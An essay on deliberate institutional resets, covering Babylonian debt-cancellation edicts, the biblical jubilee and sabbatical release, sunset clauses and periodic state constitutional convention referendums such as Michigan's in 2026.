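# Deliberate institutional resets: debt jubilees, sunset clauses and periodic constitutional revision

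## What is a deliberate reset?

A deliberate reset removes many old claims or rules at once, without war, revolution or collapse. Either a recognised authority orders it or an earlier law provides for it. Babylonian kings cancelled debts by decree. In the Hebrew Bible, sold land returns to the family that originally owned it after seven cycles of seven years. Modern legislatures pass some laws that expire on a set date, and some American states must ask voters at fixed intervals whether to rewrite the state constitution.

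Old claims also disappear through violence. Suppose a farmer in Mesopotamia around 1800 BC owes a moneylender barley and has pledged his field for it. He could be freed from the debt in two ways. An army might burn the town, killing the moneylender and burying the clay tablet that recorded the loan under his house, so that nobody comes to collect. Or the king might proclaim loans of this kind void, so that no judge will enforce the debt even though the moneylender is alive and the tablet is intact.

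The farmer is imaginary, but both endings are plausible. *The Archives of Old Assyrian Traders*, by the Assyriologist Klaas Veenhof, describes how Assyrian traders at Kanesh, a city in central Anatolia, kept their archives in their houses, and how the main period of their quarter ended in destruction around 1835 BC. A partner who lived elsewhere may still have known who owed what, so the destruction need not have freed every debtor. There is also good evidence that kings cancelled debts by decree in the same centuries.

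The fire destroys fair loans along with harsh ones, as well as the moneylender's seed corn and quite possibly the farmer, whereas a king can choose which debts to cancel. Observatory's *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age* describes two categories of debt in the earliest records, business debts in silver and farm debts in barley. Kings usually cancelled the farmers' debts and left the merchants' debts in place. But the moneylender can lobby against a king's decision, unlike a fire.

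The decree is a deliberate reset, while the burnt town is a catastrophic reset, meaning one caused by war, revolution, plague or state collapse.

### The terms

An apartment block with forty flats and twenty parking spaces can illustrate the remaining terms. Over the years the spaces went to whoever asked first, and the early arrivals have kept them.

A reset in this building would put all twenty parking spaces back into a pool and hand them out again, perhaps by lottery. Taking one space from a resident who has sold her car would be ordinary upkeep.

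A rule or holding is entrenched when it lasts because those who benefit from it can block its removal. Suppose the building needs a two-thirds vote, or 27 of its 40 flats, to change its parking rules. Any 14 flats can then block a change, and 20 have a space to lose. An arrangement that lasts because nearly everyone likes it is not entrenched in this sense, though it looks the same to an outsider.

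The trigger is whatever starts the reset. The manager might announce a new draw. The rules might schedule one for every fifth January, leave it to a vote of the residents, or require one when a measured condition is met, such as the waiting list passing ten names.

The default is what happens if nobody acts. Some gym memberships renew automatically every year until the member cancels, and others end every year unless the member signs up again. Even with the same price and equipment, a gym with the first kind of membership will have more members who never go.

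A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, agency or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which is called reauthorization. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. He thinks this difference matters a great deal because getting anything through a legislature takes so much effort. Elbridge Gerry recognized this in the first United States Congress, during a debate over whether a law on import duties should have an end date. He argued that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

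Unless Congress overrides a veto, a US bill needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president to become law. A permanent law therefore survives if any one of the three wants to keep it, while a law with a sunset clause survives past its end date only if all three do. If each decided by tossing a coin, the permanent law would survive seven times in eight and the temporary one once in eight, even if the two laws were otherwise identical. In practice, the decisions are not random, and party ties link them. The more closely the three agree, the smaller the gap between the two survival rates, and there would be no gap if they always agreed.

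It is unclear whether that makes for better law. The United States Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit, arguing that Congress would have to reconsider the army and vote on it in public, where the opposition could raise the alarm. Gersen finds this argument plausible but far from certain. Legislators may pass a temporary law more easily and examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

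### Four questions to ask of any device

Devices as far apart as a Babylonian edict and an arms treaty can still answer the same questions:

1. What triggers it?
2. What does it wipe out?
3. What holds if nobody acts?
4. Who can block or evade it?

The table gives the answers in outline, mostly as the rules stand on paper.

| Device | Trigger | What it wipes out | If nobody acts | Who can block or evade it |
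|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal debt edict | The king's decision, often on taking the throne | Certain debts and their consequences, such as bondage; in some edicts, past land sales | Debts stand | The king, by issuing none; creditors, by passing off a loan as something else |
| Jubilee | A count of years: seven cycles of seven | Sales of family land; the service of bound labourers | By the biblical rule, land returns and labourers go free | Buyers and masters who hold on, unless someone makes them let go |
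| Sunset clause | A date in the law | The law, agency or power that it covers | It lapses | Whoever can gather the votes for reauthorization |
| Periodic convention referendum | A date for the question, then a yes vote for the convention | Up to the whole constitution, once voters approve a new one | The old constitution stays | A majority of voters; officials who never put the question |
| Treaty with an end date | A date in the treaty | The parties' duties under it | It lapses, unless the text provides for automatic renewal | The parties together, by extending it |

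Several of these cells don't show whether a date triggers a reset or only a decision about whether to have one. Fourteen American states have a periodic convention referendum, a vote at fixed intervals on whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. The intervals range from ten to twenty years, according to *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America's Founding* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Voters in these states can vote up to three times, on whether to hold a convention, on who should sit in it, and on whether to accept its proposals.

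Michigan voters are asked every 16 years, most recently in November 2026, whether to hold a constitutional convention, but a yes vote is only the first of several steps toward any change. CBS News described the procedure in *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026). A yes would have led to the election of 148 delegates, a convention starting in October 2027, and a vote on the draft within 90 days of the convention's end. If voters rejected the draft, the 1963 constitution would stay in force. Inaction therefore leaves the constitution in place, whereas it ends a law that has a sunset clause.

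Not answering can affect the result in smaller ways too. In Michigan's earlier referendums, many voters skipped the convention question, and people disputed whether a yes needed a majority of everyone who turned out or only of those who answered. Under the stricter reading, leaving the line blank had the same effect as voting no. A voter initiative settled the dispute in 1960 by requiring a majority only of those who answered. The question passed the next year, and that convention wrote the 1963 constitution.

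Even an automatic reset also needs someone to start it. In Chuuk, a state of the Federated States of Micronesia, *Article XIV* of the constitution requires the legislature to ask voters at least every ten years whether to hold a convention, but the legislature may not want one. The American provisions need no vote of the legislature, as Ballotpedia explains in *Automatic ballot referral*. But Oklahoma has such a provision, and its officials have declined to put the question on a ballot since 1970.

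Blocking a reset takes different skills from evading one. Oklahoma's officials block resets by keeping the question from reaching the voters. A campaign can also block one by winning the vote. In Alaska in 2022, one group reported raising more than $4.5 million to defeat a constitutional convention, according to the Associated Press article *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. Evading a reset means letting it go ahead but escaping its effects. Rabbinic law kept the sabbatical release, the biblical cancellation of debts every seventh year, but came to allow a declaration, the prosbul, by which a creditor could still collect a loan.

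A reset often wipes out less than its text suggests. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that such laws go on affecting behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. People may keep a habit they took up because of a law.

### Reset, reform, restoration

Ordinary reform changes claims and rules one at a time, while a deliberate reset changes many at once. A court that discharges a bankrupt shopkeeper's debts examines only her case and leaves everyone else's debts in place. A debt edict clears the debts of a whole class of debtors on the same day. Michigan has amended its constitution topic by topic since 1963, whereas its 2026 ballot question concerned a "general revision".

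The distinction matters because it affects how groups resist. Under piecemeal reform, each group defends its own privilege, usually harder than anyone attacks it, and the groups may never have to consider the combined burden of their privileges on everyone else. A reset opens all the privileges to challenge at once. This can weaken the groups' resistance, since each stands to gain from the removal of the others' privileges, or it can unite them. We can't predict which from theory alone.

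The line between a reset and a reform is blurry. A sunset clause on a single narrow statute looks more like a scheduled reform. It counts as a reset to the extent that many posts, permits, subsidies and settled expectations have come to depend on the statute and would end with it.

Resets also differ in their results, and some restore an earlier state. An unusually clear example comes from a clay tablet written in the kingdom of Larsa, in southern Mesopotamia, during the reign of King Rīm-Sîn in the eighteenth century BC. Moore (2020) translates it in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*. Anyone who had bought a house, an orchard, a riverside field or a prebend (a temple office that carried an income) had to return it whole. Exchanged property also had to be returned. A buyer who had built a house on a ruined plot only had to supply another ruined plot in its place.

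Moore argues that the tablet is a royal edict or a close imitation of one, though its first editor took it for a scholastic text. Even if Moore is wrong, contracts and other records from Larsa show that Rīm-Sîn ordered the return of property on at least three occasions.

The jubilee restores in the same sense, because it returns land to the family that held it before. A constitutional convention reopens a choice, and nobody can know the outcome beforehand. The delegates might propose a new system of courts or only correct the punctuation, and the voters might reject either proposal.

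A restoring reset needs a baseline and some record or memory of it. If a reset returns land to its earlier owners, for example, a family that sold its field gets it back, but a family that never had one gets nothing, however often the reset is repeated. It also restores any unfairness in the baseline. But those who will lose from the reset can know this well in advance, as can anyone considering buying the field.

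Reopening a constitution has no baseline to return to, which makes it both attractive and frightening. Some supporters of a convention in Alaska hoped to restrict abortion or change how the state picks its judges, after failing to get either through the legislature. Opponents called a convention unnecessary and risky, and preferred amendments passed by two-thirds of each house and then put to voters. A convention can threaten entrenched interests, but it also gives them a chance to rewrite the constitution in their favor. In Michigan, opponents worried that lobbyists would use one to undo amendments that voters had already passed.

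Many devices partly restore an earlier state and partly provide an occasion to change it. When a law lapses under a sunset clause, the legal position returns roughly to what it was before the law, but the approaching expiry date also gives legislators an occasion to write a different law. A debt edict returns a farmer to his position before he borrowed, with the same field and the same chance of a bad harvest.

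### What a substitute would have to do

Interest in planned resets comes partly from a suspicion that societies have depended on unplanned ones. The historian Walter Scheidel attributes most of the great levellings of wealth to mass violence and plague, and the economist Mancur Olson thought that upheaval clears away interest groups that accumulate during long periods of stability. If advanced AI made a political order very stable, the shocks that used to break up such orders might stop. This could lead to lock-in, a sharp, lasting narrowing of the ways some feature of society could still turn out. The worry about lock-in raises the question of whether a reset agreed in advance could replace those shocks.

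A planned reset can count as a substitute only if it happens when it falls due, even when the people who will lose by it object. If it goes ahead only when they consent, it depends on their consent rather than on the plan.

A deliberate reset would also have to change who holds what. In the apartment block, if the same cars are parked in the same spaces a month after the draw, the draw has changed nothing, even if the permits are new. How long the change lasts also matters, although a reset that happens every few years can do less each time than a war that happens once a century. And the reset would have to kill far fewer people and do far less damage than the catastrophe, or there would be no point in planning it.

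A reset that passes this test is not necessarily good. A reset that ends a monopoly can also remove a minority's legal protections, and many people would reasonably hope it fails.

Reopening devices bring a further difficulty, because voters can decline to use them. Michigan's voters rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. An early count, with 16% of the votes in, had 75.6% against it, according to the local broadcaster WKAR, in *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). Such a result counts against the device if entrenched interests produced it, but not if voters were content with the constitution they had. The vote totals don't show which explanation is right. To find out, one would want to know who paid for the campaign, what voters thought a convention would do, and whether changes that most of them wanted had already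 failed in the legislature.

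## How did Mesopotamian kings cancel debts, and what did it change?

During the reign of Samsu-iluna, who ruled Babylon from 1749 to 1712 BC, a man named Sherum-ili borrowed a few shekels of silver at 20% a year. One shekel was a decent month's wage. As security, he let the lender use his field, expecting the lender to take the debt and interest out of the harvest and hand over the rest, but the lender kept the whole harvest.

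Veenhof (2020), in *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia*, tells the story from a letter of protest that Sherum-ili's patron sent to the lender. The patron told the lender to return the barley because a decree by the new king, Samsu-iluna, required anyone who had collected a debt to pay it back. He didn't mention that Samsu-iluna's father, Hammurabi, had published a law on exactly this situation, which gave the surplus to the owner of the field. The decree was worth more to Sherum-ili than the law because it cancelled the debt itself.

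The Babylonians said that a decree cancelling debts restored mīšarum, or equity. They also used the word andurārum, meaning a return to an earlier condition, and its Hebrew cognate appears in the jubilee law. The older Sumerian term, amargi, literally means "return to the mother".

### How a farmer fell into debt

Barley loans carried higher interest than silver loans. Veenhof puts the normal rate at 30% for grain and 20% for silver, while the economist Michael Hudson's Observatory essay on Bronze Age debt gives one third for barley. Hudson thinks this rate mirrored the third of the crop that sharecroppers paid as rent.

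Farmers whose debts were recorded in silver could end up paying more than the stated interest rate, because they had to repay at harvest, when barley was cheap. For example, using invented prices, say a shekel buys 200 litres of barley in the lean months and 300 litres at harvest. If a farmer takes 200 litres from a merchant, recorded as a debt of one shekel at 20% interest, he owes 1.2 shekels at harvest. That costs him 360 litres of barley, 80% more than he received. The laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom that Babylon later absorbed, date from around 1800 BC and were meant to stop creditors from profiting on the exchange rate in this way.

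Other debts began as unpaid dues. By this period the palace handed many of its fields, orchards and herds to managers, who owed it a fixed amount and kept any surplus. When a manager fell short, palace officials recorded the shortfall as a debt. The managers sublet land to sharecroppers, who could also fall into arrears, and officials and merchants lent to them on their own account.

A bad harvest, an illness or a war could leave a farmer unable to pay his debts. He might first send his wife, son or daughter to work for the lender, then pledge his field, and finally lose it. Hammurabi's laws required lenders to free these family members after three years, though Veenhof finds it hard to prove that anyone applied the rule. Sold land did not return to the family after a set period. Moore describes a customary right to buy it back, but a family that had sold its field because it lacked silver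 would have struggled to do so.

### What Ammi-saduqa cancelled

Ammi-saduqa, who ruled Babylon from 1646 to 1626 BC, issued the fullest surviving edict on debt when he took the throne. Jacob Finkelstein's translation in *Ancient Near Eastern Texts* (1969) divides it into 22 sections.

The central rule applied to anyone who had lent barley or silver at interest to "an Akkadian or an Amorite", which seems to mean the kingdom's ordinary population. The lender's tablet was void and he could not collect. If he had already forced the borrower to pay, he had to refund what he took, on pain of death. The refund covered only payments forced from the extra month at the end of the previous king's last year onward. Creditors who had rushed to collect as the reign changed therefore had to repay, but those who had forced payment earlier apparently kept what they took.

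The king did not cancel business loans. Someone who had received silver or goods for a trading journey or a joint venture still had to repay, but if the contract added interest once the term had run out, he owed only the original sum.

That exemption gave every lender a reason to describe a loan to a hungry farmer as an investment. Ammi-saduqa's officials evidently expected this. Some lenders recorded the loan as a sale or a deposit and took interest anyway. If the borrower's witnesses testified to the interest, the tablet became void. Other lenders kept the tablet and insisted that the barley had been an advance for trade. If the witnesses contradicted the lender before the god, he owed the borrower six times the loan, and he was put to death if he couldn't pay. The borrower's protection depended on finding his witnesses and persuading them to testify against a richer man.

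The king also cancelled the arrears that shepherds, farming agents, porters and country innkeepers owed the palace, and gave up the palace's share of the crops that soldiers and other crown dependents grew. The palace still took its share of barley meant for sale.

One section deals with how cancelling one debt affected another. A merchant who sold palace goods might have taken over a shepherd's arrears, so that the shepherd owed him and he owed the palace. When the king cancelled the shepherd's debt, the merchant could no longer collect it but would still have owed the palace. If he swore an oath that he had received nothing from the shepherd, officials reduced his own debt by the amount of the shepherd's.

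The king freed people as well as returning property. Citizens of seven named towns and districts, including Uruk and Isin, went free if debt had put them into bondage, as did their wives and children. A slave born in a citizen's household, whom the citizen had sold or pledged, stayed a slave, so the release restored free families to their earlier condition without changing slavery itself.

The surviving text does not order the return of land, and Moore notes that the fragments of Samsu-iluna's edicts don't either. But contracts and court records show that Babylonian kings did order such returns. In his seventeenth year, for instance, Samsu-iluna restored real estate to soldiers, "fishermen" and others who held land in exchange for service.

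### Edicts before and after

Debt cancellation was some 750 years old by Ammi-saduqa's time. Enmetena, who ruled the Sumerian city of Lagash around 2400 BC, cancelled interest-bearing loans of grain. Urukagina, who ruled there about fifty years later, swore to the city's god that he would not surrender orphans and widows to the powerful.

Scholars have disagreed about whether Urukagina cancelled debts or taxes. In *Modern (Mis)interpretations of Clean Slates*, Hudson recounts that Maurice Lambert first took Urukagina's amargi for a tax exemption, then decided it was a debt cancellation after finding Enmetena's similar proclamation. The Sumerologist Samuel Kramer read it as a tax cut, and in 1981 he wrote to *The New York Times* urging Ronald Reagan to follow Urukagina's example. The two readings overlap if farmers owed most of their debts to the palace, because cancelling those debts would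 also have been a kind of tax relief.

The record is best for Hammurabi's dynasty, partly because Babylonians named each year after an event and kings liked to commemorate their edicts this way. Hammurabi's second year was named as the one in which he "established justice in the land", a phrase that *Exercise Codex Hammurabi Wiggermann* treats as a possible reference to an edict. The list below is certainly incomplete, and some of its dates come from counting regnal years.

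| King of Babylon | Reign (BC) | Edicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hammurabi | 1792–1750 | Possibly one at the start of his reign; another around 1760 |
| Samsu-iluna | 1749–1712 | Four, including one at his accession and one in his seventeenth year |
| Abi-eshuh | 1711–1684 | One at his accession |
| Ammi-ditana | 1683–1647 | One at his accession; another around 1663 |
| Ammi-saduqa | 1646–1626 | One at his accession, the text described above |

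Veenhof estimates that edicts came about once every ten years on average in Samsu-iluna's time. The gaps varied, and Ammi-saduqa cancelled arrears going back about 17 years. A farmer could expect some relief when a king died, but he could not predict the date.

Until Moore connected the Larsa tablet with Rim-Sin's property edicts, scholars knew of such edicts only from the contracts and lawsuits they affected.

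Further north, in Assur, the city assembly rather than a king could grant relief. Veenhof translates a letter by Puzur-Ishtar, whose family had lost its houses over his father's debts. The city had ruled that anyone in this position could move back in after paying half the price, with the rest due in three instalments. Puzur-Ishtar recovered the family home by borrowing five minas, or 300 shekels, from a merchant's house to make the payment.

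Rulers issued similar decrees at Mari on the Euphrates, at Alalakh in northern Syria, and at Nuzi, a town with a largely Hurrian population. Assyrian kings were still issuing them in the first millennium BC, about a thousand years after Samsu-iluna. No texts of these decrees survive, so historians know them mostly from letters and from contract clauses, many of which creditors inserted to get around the decrees.

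### Enforcement and evasion

Babylonian judges treated the edicts as binding. Veenhof points out that letter writers regularly appealed to them, but that no appeal to Hammurabi's laws appears in the letters or in the hundreds of court records from the period. In a letter about a disputed garden, Hammurabi told his governor at Larsa to get the plaintiff a verdict that followed the decree.

To recover a field it had sold, a family had to go to court, where judges checked whether the king's edict covered the sale. This favoured families who had kept their records and dared to sue. Creditors tried to frighten debtors out of claiming relief, and where they succeeded, the dispute would have left no lawsuit in the records.

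Creditors' archives also provide evidence of debt cancellation. When a borrower repaid a loan, the lender normally gave him the tablet to destroy, but some archives contain groups of debt tablets from the same few years. Veenhof concludes that an edict had cancelled these debts and that the lenders kept the tablets anyway.

Buyers also adapted. Because an edict applied only to earlier transactions, many contracts record that the parties made them "after the decree", and some buyers may have waited until the king had acted. Moore cites a sale at Sippar, north of Babylon, made after the ruler Immerum had ordered the redemption of fields and houses. The parties would have had no reason to record the timing unless a court might otherwise undo the sale.

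Outside Babylonia, creditors went further and tried to exempt their loans from cancellation by contract. Some tablets require the borrower to pay "even when the king washes away the debts". A lender at Alalakh charged no interest and stated that cancellation would therefore not apply. At Nuzi, a creditor who lost a bondswoman to a decree demanded another woman in her place. Some Assyrian creditors accepted that they might have to give back a field or a slave but kept their claim to the silver. One of them, writing after a decree, let the debtor redeem his field only at double the original debt.

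Historians disagree about whether such clauses worked. F. R. Kraus, who published Ammi-saduqa's edict, thought they were legally worthless and served to scare debtors. Eckart Otto replied that nobody would keep writing a clause that had no effect, and Veenhof agrees with him. Both views may be right in different places, because a clause that a royal judge would ignore could still work on a farmer who never reached the judge.

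No one has found an opt-out clause in Babylonia itself. Veenhof takes this as a sign that creditors there could only resign themselves to the edicts, since the king cancelled contracts with the sun god's authority. But lenders may also have avoided such clauses because they marked a loan as one that an edict would cancel. Misdating the tablet or calling the loan a sale may have protected them better. Simonetti (2022), in *The Edicts of Debt Remission*, argues that creditors who took land in settlement did find legal ways to make the edicts ineffective.

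### How much did they change?

An edict applied only to past transactions, so a farmer could borrow again the next day from the same man at the same rate. Most loans ran for only a year, as Simonetti observes, so an edict cancelled only the past year's debts. It mattered far more for land, because a court could undo any covered sale made since the previous edict.

Suppose a king issued edicts about once every ten years, at unpredictable times. A one-year loan would then have roughly a one in ten chance of being outstanding when an edict arrived, and lenders could collect the other nine loans in ten. But if the edict covered land, a family could sue to recover a field sold at any time in those ten years. Farmers who carried arrears from one harvest to the next were more likely to have their debts cancelled, though by then many had probably lost their fields as well.

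According to Simonetti, many researchers think the edicts were losing their force, because kings issued them repeatedly while large estates kept growing and small owners disappeared. The Assyriologist Stephen Lieberman likewise argued that the need to repeat the edicts showed that they gave relief without removing the cause. Hudson answers that the kings never meant to remove it. They left lending and sharecropping in place and dealt with the damage when it became too great.

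The repetition of the edicts doesn't show whether they worked, because debts could build up again even after a successful cancellation. The disappearance of small landowners would be much better evidence of failure, if it could be measured. Historians would need to follow the fields of a single district through several edicts and check whether the families who recovered them still held them a generation later. Veenhof thinks the edicts were a serious remedy but left the problem basically unsolved, because no king changed the underlying law of debt.

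### Why did kings do it?

Hudson argues that kings cancelled debts as a deliberate policy to keep the economy solvent. In his account, debts grew faster than farmers' ability to pay, and if creditors had permanently taken the farmers and their land, the king would have lost his labourers and soldiers. Parts of the record fit this well. Samsu-iluna restored land to soldiers, and Ammi-saduqa threatened governors with death if they forced a soldier's household to take pay for harvest work.

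Other parts of the argument are weaker. Hudson attributes the growth of debt to compound interest, but in the Observatory essay he writes that silver loans at 20% double in five years, which is true of simple interest. Compounded annually, they would double in under four. His clearest statement of the military motive comes from Diodorus, a first-century BC Greek historian writing about an Egyptian pharaoh who reigned some 900 years after Ammi-saduqa. Hudson's claim that Mesopotamian kings must have reasoned the same way is an inference, though it may be correct.

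It is also unclear how regular the practice was. Lemche (1979), in *Andurārum and Mišarum*, objected to scholars who had reconstructed a single institution lasting from Enmetena to Neo-Babylonian times. Some used the biblical sabbatical and jubilee years to interpret the Mesopotamian decrees, while others used the decrees to show that the biblical years were ancient, so each side relied on the other's conclusions. The objection doesn't affect the Babylonian edicts that we can date from Babylonian records, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that the practice continued during the long gaps between them.

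Other scholars put more weight on the king's reputation. In *The motives for the mesarum edict of King Ammiṣaduqa*, Gaertner (2008) concludes that ethics and ego, rather than economics, chiefly moved Ammi-saduqa to issue his first edict. She also summarizes the other main positions. Kraus thought that a king's first edict was ideological and his later ones were economic emergency measures. Philip Nel saw the edicts as royal propaganda, combined with a wish to stimulate farming and keep people from drifting into the towns. Hannes Olivier thought the kings were relieving an unbearable situation without trying to reform the system that caused it.

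The timing of an edict partly indicates whether it was a customary gesture or a response to a debt crisis. A king's death usually had little to do with the barley harvest, so an edict at every accession looks more like custom. An edict in the middle of a reign is harder to explain that way. But an accession edict could also meet a real need. Ammi-saduqa came to the throne about 17 years after the last known remission, and plenty of debt could have built up by then. His edict was probably both good publicity and badly needed, and we can't tell from the tablets which mattered more to him.

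The surviving texts show that kings issued edicts cancelling debts, that the edicts had legal force in Babylonia, and that some people recovered property through them. They don't show what share of debtors benefited.

Debt relief cost the palace fairly little, because it could never have collected many of the arrears it forgave, as Veenhof notes, and new dues began to accumulate with the next harvest. Private lenders bore the other losses. They were also best placed to draw farmers' labour and land away from the crown.

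The king kept his estates and his officials, and he alone decided when to issue the next edict. Kings also proclaimed edicts after conquering a city, to reassure the inhabitants and win their support. In the letter announcing his accession edict, Samsu-iluna said he meant to strengthen "the tributaries (of the crown)", in Veenhof's translation.

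## Was the biblical jubilee ever carried out?

Babylonian kings chose when to cancel debts, but two laws in the Hebrew Bible set fixed intervals. Deuteronomy 15 releases debts every seventh year, and Leviticus 25 returns land and frees bound labourers every fiftieth. People often call both laws "the jubilee", which causes confusion because there is fair evidence that Jews kept a seventh year but no record that anyone kept a fiftieth.

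### Two laws

The sabbatical release deals with loans. In *Deuteronomy, Chapter 15*, as translated by the American Catholic bishops (USCCB), creditors must give up their claims on loans to a neighbour at the end of every seventh year, though they may still press a foreigner. Scholars debate whether this means cancelling the debt or only pausing collection. A pause would make some sense, because Israelites were not supposed to sow in the seventh year and a farmer would have had no harvest to pay from. Full cancellation is more likely according to the translation's notes, and the later rabbis read the law that way.

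According to USCCB's *Leviticus, Chapter 25*, a ram's horn was to announce the jubilee after seven cycles of seven years, and each family was to return to its own land. God owned the land and the Israelites were his tenants, so nobody could sell it permanently. A family that had sold a field, or one of their relatives, could buy it back at any time. If they could never afford to, they were to get it back at the jubilee. A man so poor that he had sold himself to another Israelite was to work as a hired labourer until the jubilee and then go home with his children.

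The jubilee had exceptions. Someone who sold a house in a walled town had one year to buy it back, after which the buyer's family kept it for ever. Village houses counted as farmland and returned to their original owners at the jubilee. According to the notes to the translation, the rules differed because Israelite families lived off their fields. Foreign slaves did not go free, and owners could leave them to their own children.

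The verse that announces the jubilee proclaims liberty to all the inhabitants of the land, which is hard to reconcile with keeping foreigners enslaved. Stökl (2018) concludes in *'Proclaim Liberty Throughout all the Land unto all the Inhabitants Thereof!'* that the law mainly aimed to secure a minimum of land for every Israelite family, and that personal freedom mattered mostly as a means to that end.

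The two laws also differ on when servants go free. Deuteronomy frees a Hebrew servant after six years, while a labourer under Leviticus might wait decades. Some rabbis held that a servant went free on whichever date came first, and others thought that the laws covered different kinds of servant.

### What the calendar changed

Kaplan (2019), in *The Credibility of Liberty*, compares the jubilee with the Mesopotamian edicts. In Leviticus, a standing command from God requires a jubilee every fifty years, whoever is king.

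This took away the king's power to withhold a release, but also his role in enforcing it. Babylonian families could take a royal edict to a royal judge. Leviticus names no official who would make a buyer leave a field. In it, God tells buyers and sellers to fear him, and in the next chapter he threatens the whole nation with exile if it disobeys.

Relief on a fixed calendar also comes regardless of need. A family that sold its field just after a jubilee would wait almost half a century for its return, so the field might go to the sellers' grandchildren, while a family that sold three years before a jubilee would wait only three years. A Babylonian king could instead grant relief in response to a run of bad harvests.

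The largest change was that everyone knew the date in advance. An Israelite buyer could count the years and adjust his offer.

### The price of a field

Leviticus 25:15–16 requires the price of land to rise with the number of years left before the jubilee, because the seller is selling that number of harvests. A field that nets 10 shekels a year would cost 300 shekels with thirty harvests left and 30 shekels with three left.

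A buyer with other uses for his silver would offer less, because he has to wait for most of those harvests. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, a shekel due in a year is worth about 0.91 shekels to him today. Ignoring the fallow years, thirty annual harvests of 10 shekels each are worth about 94 shekels to him, and three are worth about 25. He would value the field at 100 shekels if he could keep it forever, so a jubilee thirty years away lowers his offer by only 6 shekels, while one three years away lowers it by 75.

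A low price gives the family less when it sells the field, but it also makes the field easier to get back early, because the family has to refund the buyer's payment for the harvests he has not yet had. If the buyer paid 94 shekels for thirty harvests and the family returns after ten, two thirds of the harvests remain and the refund is about 63 shekels. At the same discount rate, those twenty harvests are worth about 85. If he had paid the full 300, the family would owe him 200.

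A sale on these terms is a lease, because the buyer has received the harvests he paid for by the time the jubilee arrives. Harbin (2012), in *The Manumission of Slaves in Jubilee and Sabbath Years*, concludes that the jubilee cancelled no debts, because the seller owed the buyer nothing. He puts the longest possible lease at 42 harvests, since seven of the 49 years were fallow. He also objects to calling the jubilee a redistribution of land, because the seller's family had owned the field all along.

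Harbin thinks the sabbatical release and the jubilee dealt with financial troubles of different sizes. Repairing a broken plough might cost two thirds of a shekel, about a month's wages, which a farmer could borrow and repay after a harvest or two. The sabbatical release covered loans of this kind. Replacing an ox might cost 20 shekels, too much to repay before the next release, so the farmer would lease out a field instead.

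The notes to the bishops' translation, however, mention a release of debts in the jubilee year, and Josephus, a first-century Jewish historian, wrote that debts were cancelled then. Harbin's reading fits the verses about land well but those about labourers less well, because Leviticus describes people who have become poor and indebted before they sell themselves. Harbin supposes that such a man had leased out his field and was working on it for wages, which is possible, though the text doesn't mention it.

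No verse in Leviticus 25 seems to cancel a loan. If people had kept both the jubilee and the sabbatical release of debts, it would hardly have mattered whether the jubilee also cancelled loans, because the forty-ninth year was a sabbatical year and unpaid loans would have lapsed just before the jubilee began.

The pricing rule made the jubilee much less alarming to the rich than a surprise edict. Kaplan thinks the terms favoured the creditor, who might farm the land for decades. They also meant that a family could raise little money by selling land when a jubilee was near. If it needed 50 shekels with three harvests to go, its field would sell for only about 25.

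### The evidence that anyone kept them

The Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Significance of the Sabbatical Year* reports no textual evidence that Israelites observed the sabbatical year or the jubilee in the First Temple period, which ended when the Babylonians destroyed Jerusalem in 587 or 586 BC. Wacholder's *The Calendar of Sabbatical Cycles During the Second Temple* finds no record of a jubilee in the centuries after the exile either. Nearly all the rabbis of the Talmud accepted that Jews had not kept the jubilee in that period. One rabbinic explanation was that the law applied only while all the inhabitants of Israel lived in the land, so it had lapsed when the northern kingdom fell in 722 BC.

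The nearest thing to a jubilee in the Bible comes from the last siege of Jerusalem. King Zedekiah got the city's slave-owners to agree to free their Hebrew labourers, and Jeremiah 34 uses the same word for this release as Leviticus. The owners freed them but soon forced them back into service. Lisbeth Fried and David Freedman take this as evidence of a regular jubilee. Kaplan disagrees, and follows Joseph Blenkinsopp in seeing a desperate emergency measure. The passage refers to a release after seven years rather than fifty, and freeing labourers during a crisis looks more like what Mesopotamian kings did than like a scheduled jubilee.

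In Nehemiah 5, set in the fifth century BC, poor Judeans complain that creditors have taken their fields and their children. Nehemiah, who governed Judah for the Persians, shames the creditors in public until they promise to give the fields back. The jubilee would have been an obvious law to cite, but Stökl points out that the text mentions neither Leviticus 25 nor Deuteronomy 15. He infers that the writers either did not know these laws or thought that nobody could enforce them.

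There is more evidence for the sabbatical year, observed every seventh year, than for the jubilee. In Nehemiah 10, the people swear to forgo the crops of the seventh year and the collection of every debt. Wacholder thinks they were reviving a neglected custom rather than starting a new one. In the late 160s BC, the fortress of Beth-Zur, south of Jerusalem, fell to a Seleucid army because its defenders had run out of food, a shortage that 1 Maccabees attributes to the sabbatical year. Julius Caesar later excused the Jews from a tax every seventh year because they neither sowed nor picked fruit then.

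The siege and the tax exemption show that people left their fields fallow, but they don't prove that lenders gave up their loans. The evidence about debts includes the oath in Nehemiah and a promissory note of the first century AD from Wadi Murabba'at in the Judean desert, which Wacholder cites. On the usual reading, the borrower promises to repay even in a sabbatical year. Like the clauses that creditors outside Babylonia wrote against royal edicts, this promise suggests that some borrowers did claim the release.

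The jubilee was probably not in force during the Second Temple period, from the late sixth century BC to AD 70. Leaving fields fallow affected a siege and a Roman tax enough to be recorded, and a year in which buyers all over the country handed back their farms should have left at least as much evidence. We don't know about earlier centuries, because the lack of evidence from the time of the kings proves little. Judah's scribes wrote mostly on papyrus and leather, which rot, and hardly any of their contracts survive.

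Kaplan thinks we can't tell whether the jubilee was carried out without new evidence, but he argues that ancient Israelites could have found the law believable. Most of them farmed land around small villages of perhaps two hundred people, organised by kinship, and this continued under the kings. People there would have known which family a field belonged to. Israel's neighbours in Mesopotamia also had a long tradition of releasing debtors and slaves.

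The Mesopotamian parallels partly answer those who dismiss the jubilee as a fantasy, such as Roland de Vaux, who called it "a dead letter". They show that a ruler could order a release and enforce it, at least sometimes. But the jubilee was new in that it was supposed to happen every fifty years without a ruler ordering it, and the parallels don't show that a society could do this.

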